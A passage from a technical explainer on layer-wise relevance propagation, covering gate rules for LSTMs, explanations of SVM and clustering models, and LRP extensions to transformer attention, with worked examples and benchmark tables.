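where C is a constant. The expansion starts from a nearby point at which R is zero, so that the first-order terms account for the relevance. Since σ(u) is never zero, R can be zero only where v = 0, and the nearest such point keeps u as it is. The two first-order terms are then

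gate: σ′(u) · tanh(0) · C · (u − u) = 0

signal: σ(u) · tanh′(0) · C · (v − 0) = σ(u) · v · C

The gate's term vanishes, and the signal's term has v where the original function had tanh(v). When tanh(v) is 0.5, v is about 0.55, so this term is 10% too large. When tanh(v) is 0.96, the term is about twice the correct size. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that the result is exact if the identity or a ReLU replaces tanh.

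Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, derive the proportional rule by expanding the product of two positive factors around a different point, where both have the same value a. As a approaches zero, the ratio of the first-order terms approaches the ratio of the factors. They prefer to rescale both factors to between 0 and 1 before applying the rule, and they list half-each as an alternative. However, their expansion recovers only the ratio. For factors of 0.8 and 0.5 and a = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.013, while the product is 0.4. The expansion behind signal-takes-all accounts for much more of the relevance, so it is the better argument for a standard LSTM.

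Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that signal-takes-all equals gradient times input with the gate held constant. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, likewise treat gates as weights that vary between time steps. The heatmap therefore explains a simpler network, whose gates stay at the values they had for this input.

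The main objection to signal-takes-all is that a word can affect the prediction by opening or closing a gate, and the rule gives it no credit for doing so. Arras and colleagues anticipated this objection in their 2017 paper, arguing that the gate has already set how much relevance reaches the product. For example, if the gate falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the product falls from 0.4 to 0.05, and its share of the relevance from the layer above shrinks too. This is a good reason not to count the gate again when calculating the signal's share, but it still gives no credit to the word that set the gate, which may be the more important one.

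In practice, the rule nevertheless clearly outperformed the other three on standard LSTMs, both in addition and subtraction tasks and in tests that delete words.

### Heatmaps of movie reviews

The 2017 paper applied the rule to a bidirectional LSTM that other researchers had trained on movie reviews. One LSTM reads the sentence from left to right, another reads it from right to left, and an output layer combines their final outputs. The model chooses among five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". It classified 46.3% of the 2,210 test sentences correctly. When neutral sentences were left out and it only had to separate positive from negative, it was right 82.9% of the time.

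LRP gives each word a signed score. For the class "very negative", words such as "waste" and "horrible" had positive relevance, and "funny" and "thrilling" had negative relevance. The squared gradient, which cannot be negative, marked "thrilling" as important without showing that it counted against the class. Arras and colleagues ranked all the words in the test set by their relevance for "very positive". The top ten for LRP included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while the top ten for the squared gradient included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". The LRP list was not perfect, since it also contained "wall" and "screen".

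The relevance of a negation depends on the next word. In heatmaps for the class "very negative", "not" had negative relevance before "horrible" and positive relevance before "good". The network can produce this effect in two ways. The right-to-left LSTM processes "good" before "not". In the left-to-right LSTM, the output after "not" feeds into the signal for "good", so some of the relevance at "good" flows back to "not".

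Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, checked whether this pattern holds beyond a few selected sentences. They averaged the heatmaps of many short phrases, using the class that the model predicted:

| Type of phrase | Number of phrases | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 213 | not 2.5, good −1.4 |
| "very good" | 347 | very 1.1, good 4.5 |
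| "very bad" | 173 | very 0.8, bad 4.3 |
| "not very good" | 1,745 | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 |

The words in the table stand for groups of words with similar meanings. In "not good", the negation supports the negative prediction and "good" counts against it. An intensifier has the same sign as the word it strengthens, but a smaller score. Since "not" gets substantial relevance even though the gates get none, at least part of its effect must pass through the signals. The researchers chose the phrases based on the model's predictions to keep its mistakes out of the averages as far as possible, so the table shows how the model handles negation when it predicts correctly.

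Heatmaps can also suggest why the model makes a mistake. It misclassified the favourable sentence "it never fails to engage us", and the heatmap indicates that it ignored "never". Yet it classified "never engages us" as negative, so it can take "never" into account. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation. In another test, the model rated "never a must-see film" as very positive but handled "neither a must-see film" correctly. Testing variants like these is a useful supplement to a heatmap because it checks the suspected cause on the model itself.

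### LSTMs built to be easier to explain

Another approach is to change the network instead of the rule. Arras and colleagues describe an LSTM with restrictions that make LRP simpler. The forget gate always equals 1, so relevance no longer fades with time. The signal is always positive, so entries in the memory cannot cancel each other out. The signal depends only on the current input, and the gates depend only on the cell's previous outputs, so new information can enter only through the signal. The memory can now only grow, so negative biases keep the signals and the input gate small.

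If the memory starts at zero and the network makes its prediction at the last step, the relevance R of a single cell's output divides into

Rₜ = iₜzₜ / Σₛ iₛzₛ · R

Each step gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the memory. Entries of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would divide a relevance of 5 into 1, 3 and 1. A second version also removes the output gate, which can otherwise hide an entry until a later input reveals it. The simplest version has no gates. These networks may need more memory cells to solve the same task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who describe similar designs, warn that using gates that get no relevance can cause inconsistencies.

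These networks were developed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. If the reward comes only at the end of a long episode, it is hard to tell which actions earned it. In RUDDER, an LSTM learns to predict the total reward from the sequence of situations and actions. An explanation method then divides the prediction among the steps, and each step's share becomes an immediate reward. This redistribution doesn't change which strategy is best.

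Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three methods for this division, including LRP, but prefer to take the difference between successive predictions. LRP uses information from later in the sequence, which can make the new rewards vary more. All their experiments use differences, so RUDDER's results are not evidence for LRP. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still uses the simplified network, implementing RUDDER with prediction differences and an LSTM without forget and output gates.

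Arras and colleagues applied LRP to this kind of network in a small game where an agent moves left or right to collect a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. In the example they show, signal-takes-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The LSTM had stored that the agent had the bag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the bag affected the prediction through a gate. The proportional and half-each rules gave relevance to the bag and the moves that led to it, although a little relevance remained trapped in the cell.

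The objection to signal-takes-all predicts this failure. The signal in this network is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the Taylor argument for the rule does not apply either. The choice of gate rule therefore depends on the LSTM's design. The experiment compared heatmaps for individual episodes and did not test whether an agent would learn faster from the resulting rewards.

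## How support vector machine predictions are decomposed

A support vector machine has neither gates nor neurons. Its score

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x)

is a sum over support vectors, while a heatmap needs a sum over the parts of the input. To explain an SVM, LRP has to turn one sum into the other. Bach and colleagues showed how to do this for the image classifiers of the time in their 2015 paper. From 2018 on, other work took a different route and rewrote kernel models as neural networks.

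### The image pipeline

In the early 2010s, SVMs were among the top entries in image-recognition competitions. A typical pipeline computed the summary vector for the SVM in three stages:

1. A program laid a dense grid of small, overlapping regions over the image and computed a local feature l for each region. SIFT, a common choice, summarises the edges in a region in 128 numbers.
2. It compared each local feature with a vocabulary from the training phase, either a list of visual words or a mixture of Gaussian distributions. This gave a value mⱼ(l) for every dimension j of the image's summary vector.
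3. It pooled these values over all local features, usually by averaging, into one vector x. This vector was a histogram of visual words or a Fisher vector.

In one of the pipelines that Bach and colleagues tested, each local feature was assigned to its four nearest visual words, with the weight halving from each word to the next nearest. This mapping is discontinuous where two words swap ranks, but LRP can still be applied to it.

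### Three steps back to the pixels

The backward pass starts by dividing the score among the dimensions of x. This is exact if the kernel is itself a sum over dimensions, as the linear kernel and the histogram intersection kernel are. The latter adds up the overlap of two histograms:

k(xᵢ, x) = Σⱼ min(xᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

Each dimension then gets its own terms from all the support vectors, plus an equal share of the bias. With V dimensions, this gives

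Rⱼ = b/V + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ min(xᵢⱼ, xⱼ)

Other kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, combine all dimensions in one exponential and do not split in this way. For these, Bach and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀ at which the score is zero:

Rⱼ = (xⱼ − x₀ⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x₀)

A program can find x₀ by searching along the line from x to an example with the opposite prediction. Many points can serve as x₀, and the explanation depends on which one the program uses. Bach and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the smallest approximation error or averaging over several.

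The error can be large. Take an SVM with a single input, a positive support vector at 1, a negative one at −1, and the score

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²)

The score is zero at x₀ = 0, where the slope is about 1.47. For x = 1, the expansion assigns the input a relevance of 1.47, although the score is 0.98. For x = 2, it assigns 2.94, about eight times the score of 0.37.

Next, each dimension divides its relevance among the local features, in proportion to what they contributed to it:

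R(l) = Σⱼ Rⱼ · mⱼ(l) / Σₗ′ mⱼ(l′)

This is the basic rule, with mⱼ(l) as the contribution. A dimension to which no local feature contributed needs separate treatment, since the absence of a visual word can also change the score. Bach and colleagues divide the relevance of such a dimension equally among all the local features. This preserves the total relevance, but the heatmap cannot show the absence itself because it has no location in the image.

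Finally, the method divides each local feature's relevance evenly among the pixels of its region, then adds up each pixel's shares from all the regions that contain it. This even division makes the heatmaps coarse. Bach and colleagues trained an SVM to tell image tiles with polygons from tiles with only circles or nothing. The tiles were 102 by 102 pixels, and the larger SIFT regions were 36 by 36. Although the training labels did not include the shapes' positions, the heatmap was positive around polygons and weakly negative around circles. Pixels just outside a shape were also coloured, because they shared a region with its edge.

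Lapuschkin and colleagues observed the same coarseness when they compared a Fisher vector SVM with a convolutional network on similar photographs. The last step is in effect the flat rule, which discards information about which edges inside a region mattered. The heatmaps can still reveal errors on the scale of a region. In the 2015 paper, the heatmap of a cat classifier marked wood and plaster whose texture resembled fur.

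### A worked example

Suppose that an SVM with the histogram intersection kernel has a bias of 0 and two support vectors, each with α = 1. The positive one is (0.6, 0.4) and the negative one is (0.1, 0.9). For the test point (0.5, 0.5), the terms of the score are:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive support vector | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Negative support vector | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
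| Total | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The score is 0.3. LRP uses the bottom row, so the two dimensions get 0.4 and −0.1.

Now suppose that the image has two local features, which map to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) and average to the test point. The values in each dimension add up to 1, so the relevance scores are

0.4 · 0.8 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.30

0.4 · 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.8 = 0

If each region contains 100 pixels and the regions do not overlap, every pixel in one region gets 0.003 and every pixel in the other gets 0.

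The SVM did use the local feature, but its contributions of 0.08 through one dimension and −0.08 through the other cancel out, giving it a score of 0. Removing it would still change the prediction. If the image contained only the other local feature, the pooled vector would be (0.8, 0.2) and the prediction would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Removing a local feature gives the remaining ones more weight in the average, and the backward pass does not account for this change.

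The heatmap also leaves out the right-hand column of the table, which divides the same score among the training examples. This column would help someone who suspects that a photograph in the training set is mislabelled, because a large value for a single support vector points directly to the photograph. LRP loses this information in its first step, when it adds up the support vectors.

### Fisher vectors

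Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, worked out the details for Fisher vectors. The vocabulary is a mixture of K Gaussian distributions, each with a mean and a variance for every one of the D numbers in a local feature. For each distribution, a local feature produces 1 + 2D values. One measures how strongly the local feature belongs to the distribution, D values measure its deviation from the mean, and another D compare the squared deviation with the variance. The values for the mean of distribution k are

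m(l) = qₖ(l) / √πₖ · (l − μₖ) / σₖ

where qₖ(l) is the degree to which l belongs to the distribution, πₖ is the distribution's weight in the mixture, μₖ is its mean and σₖ its standard deviation. With 100 distributions and local features of 64 numbers, the Fisher vector has 12,900 dimensions.

The pipeline averages these values over the image, replaces each average with its square root (keeping the sign), and scales the whole vector to length 1. A linear SVM then computes the score. Because the kernel is linear, all the support vectors merge into a single weight vector w, so the program does not need to store them. The relevance of dimension j is wⱼ times its normalised value, plus a share of the bias.

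The step from dimensions to local features is the difficult one. Contributions to a histogram of visual words are all positive, but deviations from a mean have both signs and can nearly cancel, which makes the basic rule unstable. *Analyzing Classifiers* compares two remedies, the epsilon rule with ε = 100 and a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions.

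To choose between the LRP versions, Bach and colleagues replaced local features with random draws from the mixture, in order of relevance, and measured how fast the score fell. They tested 5,774 correct detections, replacing up to 10,000 of an average of 69,000 local features per image. The epsilon rule with ε = 100 gave the best results, even though it violates conservation. All the LRP versions were more informative than a random order, but that is a weak baseline. The test also replaced local features rather than pixels, so it didn't evaluate the final, coarsest step.

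These settings produced the heatmaps that revealed the source tag on horse photographs and the same model's reliance on water to recognise boats.

### Rewriting a one-class model as a network

The SVM with a single input also shows why gradients explain kernel models badly. As x moves from 1 to 2, away from the decision boundary, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.37 because x gets further from every support vector. The slope at 2 is negative, so gradient times input assigns −1.47 to the only input, even though the positive prediction is due entirely to that input.

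Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, avoid this problem by rewriting the model before explaining it. Their subject is the one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples only and detects anomalies. Its score

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x)

is high for typical inputs and close to zero for anomalies. If every training example is a support vector with the same weight, g is a kernel density estimate, so the same method explains anomaly detectors of that type.

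They argue that typical and anomalous inputs need different explanations. An input is typical if it resembles any of the support vectors. They divide its score into the terms αᵢk(xᵢ, x), which assigns all the relevance to training examples rather than input features. When an input coincides with a lone support vector, the kernel falls off equally in every direction, so there is no reason to prefer one feature over another.

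An input is anomalous if it is far from all the support vectors. Since g flattens out near zero, Kauffmann and colleagues measure the anomaly by o(x) = −log g(x), which keeps growing with distance. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, a network with two layers computes it:

hᵢ = ‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²) − log αᵢ

o = −log Σᵢ exp(−hᵢ)

The upper layer is a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the nearest support vectors. In the backward pass, support vector i therefore gets the share

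pᵢ = exp(−hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−hₖ)

of the relevance. It passes this on to the input features in proportion to their squared differences from xᵢ, up to a limit of pᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²). With one support vector at (0, 0), α = 1 and σ = 1, the input (3, 1) has an anomaly score of 5, and its features get 4.5 and 0.5. Because of the squares, no feature can count against an anomaly, and the heatmap doesn't show whether a value was too high or too low.

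Kauffmann and colleagues tested this on pairs of panels, each 28 by 28 pixels. In normal examples, the left panel showed a particular digit and the right was blank. When they added a second digit on the right, the relevance correctly moved there. When they also replaced the left digit with another, both panels got relevance. A simpler detector, a single Gaussian distribution with a variance for each pixel, largely missed the left panel in that case.

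They also trained a one-class SVM on neutral online comments and applied it to personal attacks. In one sarcastic insult, the most relevant word was "fantastic". Kauffmann and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model detected irony, since the word was rare in neutral comments. Words missing from a comment, such as "the" and "to", also received relevance because their absence was unusual.

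### Clusters

The same approach works for clustering, which groups data without labels. In k-means clustering, each cluster k has a centre μₖ, and every point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, express the evidence that x belongs to cluster c as the log-odds of membership. It equals β times a soft minimum, over all the other clusters k, of

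hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

where β sets how sharply membership changes at the boundary. The squares of x cancel, which leaves an ordinary linear neuron for each competing cluster. The soft minimum passes most of the relevance to the closest competitor, and the linear neurons pass it on to the inputs. A user can also follow the relevance through one competitor at a time. For a handwritten "3", the part that came through the competitor "5" marked the top of the digit.

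If the clustering uses a Gaussian kernel, the network needs a linear neuron for every pair of examples from two clusters, plus two more pooling layers. The number of neurons then grows with the square of the cluster size. Kauffmann and colleagues limited this number in their experiment on handwritten digits by summarising each class in ten support vectors. They fixed the clusters to the true digit classes and compared how well the models represented them. Standard k-means assigned 63% of the digits correctly, while the kernel version assigned more than 90% correctly. Its heatmaps also followed the digits more closely.

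In a deletion test, the method beat sensitivity and gradient times input but lost to two slower methods, one of them integrated gradients. Those two had an advantage because their reference image also supplied the test's replacement pixels.

Another experiment clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%. However, the explanations showed that two messages from different newsgroups were put in the same cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the clusters were more meaningful than one would expect from the purity. The examples support this for the messages shown, but a few selected messages are not enough to establish how good the whole clustering is.

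### SVM classifiers as networks

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extended the approach to ordinary SVM classifiers with the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − u‖²). Here γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance and has nothing to do with the gamma rule. Their network has a linear neuron for each pair of a positive support vector uᵢ and a negative one uₖ:

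zᵢₖ = 2(uᵢ − uₖ) · (x − mᵢₖ) + (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αₖ)

where mᵢₖ is the midpoint between the two. A soft maximum over the positive support vectors and a soft minimum over the negative ones then give the output g(x).

Without a bias, the SVM computes f = P − N and the network computes g = (1/γ) log(P/N), where P is the input's total weighted similarity to the positive support vectors and N is the total for the negative ones. Both are positive exactly when P is larger than N, so they always predict the same class. But in the single-input example with γ = 1, the evidence g grows with distance from the boundary, from 4 at x = 1 to 8 at x = 2, while f falls. If the SVM has a bias, Bley and colleagues treat it as an extra support vector located at x itself.

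In the backward pass, each pair gets a share pᵢpₖ of the relevance, where pᵢ and pₖ are largest for the support vectors nearest to x. The input features get

R = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢpₖ (x − η mᵢₖ) ⊙ 2(uᵢ − uₖ)

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The setting η, between 0 and 1, determines the reference point. With η = 0, the formula is gradient times input on the rewritten network, and with η = 1 it compares x with the midpoint of each pair. Bley and colleagues use η = 0 for nearly linear SVMs and raise it with γ, up to 0.8 at γ = 10. The double sum separates into sums over single support vectors, so an explanation costs only about as much as two predictions.

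The scores explain g, not the SVM's own output f, and they add up to g only approximately. As in the 2015 method, the final sum also doesn't show the training examples separately, although the shares pᵢ and pₖ are available from earlier steps.

Bley and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets by removing features in order of relevance. After each removal they recorded +1 if the SVM still predicted the original class and −1 if it did not, and then averaged. Lower values are better. The table shows five of the datasets, with occlusion and sampled Shapley values for comparison:

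| Dataset | γ | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Shapley values | LRP on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 3 | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.460 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Car evaluation | 3 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |

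LRP ranked first on six datasets and second on two. It helped most on the images, which have 784 features, and made practically no difference for the almost linear SVM in the last row. The comparison somewhat favours LRP because Bley and colleagues tuned its settings on synthetic data with the same deletion score and allowed the Shapley method only ten random orders of removal per input.

Plain gradient times input did better on the rewritten network than on the original SVM for every dataset, and the LRP rules improved the results further. Much of the improvement therefore comes from replacing f with g rather than from the propagation rules.

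Bley and colleagues also used the method to study what an SVM had learned about 4,894 white wines from chemical measurements and tasters' ratings. With a very small γ, the relevance of each measurement rose or fell almost linearly with its value. With a larger γ, the effect of sugar depended on chloride. In wines low in chloride, moderate sugar raised the predicted quality, while low or high sugar lowered it. In wines high in chloride, more sugar always lowered the predicted quality, perhaps because sweetness makes saltiness more noticeable.

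## Extension to transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a vector. Its layers repeatedly update these vectors using attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks (MLPs), which process each token separately. The existing rules can handle the linear layers that make up most of an MLP, but attention needs new rules.

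An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. A match score compares the query of token j with the key of token i:

qᵢⱼ = (queryⱼ · keyᵢ) / √d

where d is the length of the key. The softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ)

The head's output for token j is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

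yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼvᵢ

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each component and divides the result by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

### Where conservation breaks

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) started from gradient times input, the counterpart of the basic rule, and calculated how much relevance each component of a transformer conserves.

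In an attention head, a token affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. For centred inputs, Ali and colleagues prove that the total relevance changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors. The change is zero if the scores and vectors are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the head computes the scores from the same vectors.

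Layer normalisation causes a larger error. It passes on only the fraction ε / (variance + ε) of the relevance, or about a millionth if the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶. This is because multiplying all the components by the same factor leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the contributions that gradient times input assigns to them add up to almost zero.

The effect also appears in trained models. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of the gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

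### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by holding part of the computation constant during the backward pass. They treat the attention weights as if they were the fixed weights of a linear layer, so the values get all the relevance:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼvᵢ / (Σₖ pₖⱼvₖ) · R(yⱼ)

Ali and colleagues also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation. A programmer can implement both rules by marking these quantities as constants and running gradient times input on the modified network. With these changes, the scores added up to nearly the model's output. They attribute the remaining difference to biases.

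This is the signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs applied to attention, and Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work as a precedent. The attention weight corresponds to the gate and the value to the signal. The Taylor argument for the LSTM rule also applies, because an attention weight is never exactly zero. Unlike LSTM gates, attention weights add up to 1, so a token that receives more attention reduces the weights of all the others.

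The main objection to signal-takes-all applies here too. The queries and keys get no relevance, so a question word that directs attention to the right sentence in a passage gets no relevance for doing so, only for the information in its own value vector.

Ali and colleagues tested the two rules separately on nine datasets. They started from an empty input, added tokens (or parts of a graph) in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The normalisation rule alone improved on gradient times input on all nine datasets, and the attention rule alone on only six. Adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule raised the score by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation rule, which is the less controversial of the two.

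### Relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that constant attention weights leave the softmax out of the explanation. Their method sends relevance through both factors of the product. For one component of the output, the weight and the value each get

pᵢⱼvᵢ / (2yⱼ + ε) · R(yⱼ)

This combines the half-each rule from the LSTM comparison with the epsilon rule for the sum. The relevance of each value is the sum of its shares from all the outputs, and the relevance of each attention weight is the sum of its shares from all the components.

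The attention weights pass their relevance on to the match scores by a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax:

R(qᵢⱼ) = qᵢⱼ · (R(pᵢⱼ) − pᵢⱼ Σₖ R(pₖⱼ))

Each match score is itself a sum of products, so the query and the key get half of its relevance each.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that when all the match scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N. This weight resembles a bias, so they let a bias term absorb part of the relevance. Earlier variants that enforced conservation at the softmax were numerically unstable.

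For layer normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as treating the divisor as a constant. They also derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition.

A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose that a head attends to two tokens with match scores of 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and −2, the output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With a relevance of 2.5 and a negligible ε, the scores are:

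| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Match score 1 | Match score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.87 |
| AttnLRP, both match scores raised by 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.18 | −0.56 | 1.87 |

The softmax absorbs the missing 0.63. The last row also shows that raising both match scores by 1 changes the explanation, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same. A bias in the key layer has this effect because it adds the same vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's match scores by the same amount. Two transformers that always make the same predictions can therefore get different heatmaps.

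*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with equal splitting. If a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three factors get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Some transformers without a softmax can multiply queries, keys and values in either order, so the order can affect their heatmaps.

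Treating attention weights as constant avoids both problems, but AttnLRP can also assign relevance to the neurons that compute the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on an image transformer and two language models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL with about 3 billion, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. A study by You and colleagues also found that AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, but that relevance scores computed with constant weights more closely match leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one token.

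### Gaps in the remaining layers

A heatmap also depends on how relevance is propagated through the rest of the transformer. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of the 2022 method used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the MLPs. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, for which gradient times input does not conserve relevance. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so gradient times input would give the input 29% more relevance than the output had. Passing the output's relevance to the input unchanged avoids this.

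Another gap is the positional encoding, which a transformer uses to represent the order of the tokens. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods ignore this encoding, which violates conservation. In Ali and colleagues' conservation check, the input vectors already contained the positions, so a token's score combined the relevance of the word with that of its position.

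### Rules for operations instead of layers

New architectures keep requiring new propagation rules. *MambaLRP* (2024) introduced rules for Mamba, a network that processes sequences without attention. On a model with 130 million parameters, these rules largely restored conservation of relevance, except for what the biases absorbed.

In December 2025, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias released DynamicLRP to try to end this cycle (*Always Keep Your Promises*). They wrote rules for 47 basic operations, including addition, matrix multiplication and softmax, rather than for named layers such as attention. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph from the output back to the input. It processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result.

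The difficulty is that the graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. To divide the relevance of a sum c = a + b, the program needs a and b. The gradient of a sum is always 1, so the software discards both numbers to save memory. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, which Lee and colleagues call a promise, and proceeds as follows:

1. It continues down the graph from each missing number until it finds an operation whose result is available.
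2. It repeats the operations in between to reconstruct the missing number.
3. Once it has both numbers, it divides the relevance and sends each share down the path it has just searched.

For example, if a is a reshaped copy of a stored matrix, the program finds the matrix and repeats the reshaping to obtain a. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can block this search because two branches may each wait for the other. The program then looks ahead for the missing number but holds back the relevance until the rest of it has arrived. It can reuse the search paths to explain further predictions of the same model.

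The rule for addition has a weakness. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute values:

R(a) = R(c) · abs(a) / (abs(a) + abs(b))

If a = 3, b = −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, the basic rule assigns 3 to a and −1 to b, but this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. As a result, b appears to have raised the sum when it lowered it, as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample for linear models. Residual connections are additions, so the problem can arise in every layer of a transformer.

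Lee and colleagues checked the coverage of their rules on 15 models for images, sound and text, including ResNet-50, Whisper, GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Mamba. The largest language model tested, Llama 3.2, has about 1 billion parameters. The rules covered all but 25 of roughly 31,000 operations, or 99.92%. The abstract gives 99.99%, which does not match these counts. Coverage measures whether a rule exists for an operation, not whether the resulting heatmap is faithful. Lee and colleagues argue that each operation conserves relevance, but they do not report how closely the final scores add up to a model's output.

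One test of accuracy used questions whose answers are passages in a given text. For RoBERTa-large (335 million parameters), the token with the highest relevance lay inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases and inside the correct answer in 93.7%. For Flan-T5-large (780 million), the figures were 98.6% and 95.1%. A method that just marked the model's answer would score 100% on the first measure, so the test doesn't show whether the heatmap identifies the words that led the model to its answer.

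Lee and colleagues compared DynamicLRP with existing implementations on two image models. The deletion score in the table is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores about zero.

| Model | Implementation | Deletion score | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
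| Image transformer (ViT-B-16) | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| Image transformer (ViT-B-16) | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP was faster on one model and slower on the other, and it used about 65% more memory on both. On the image transformer, Lee and colleagues chose settings that resembled AttnLRP's and skipped the softmax, so the equal scores are not a test of the softmax rule. DynamicLRP removes much of the programming work for a new architecture, but the user still has to choose the rules.

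### Uses inside language models

Every backward pass also produces relevance scores for intermediate neurons, and some researchers are more interested in these than in heatmaps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads and ranked them by relevance, as part of a study of which heads a transformer needs.

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find individual neurons in Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. One neuron in the 17th feed-forward network responded to texts about cold and raised the probability of words related to ice and winter sports. The researchers changed the model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off that neuron and activating others. This intervention confirmed that the neurons affected the output, which a heatmap alone cannot do.

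Other researchers look for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. The standard method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. A faster approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component.

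In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, a component's relevance divided by its activation. Their method, relevance patching, needs the same number of passes as the gradient version. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant, and split relevance equally between the two factors multiplied at each MLP gate.

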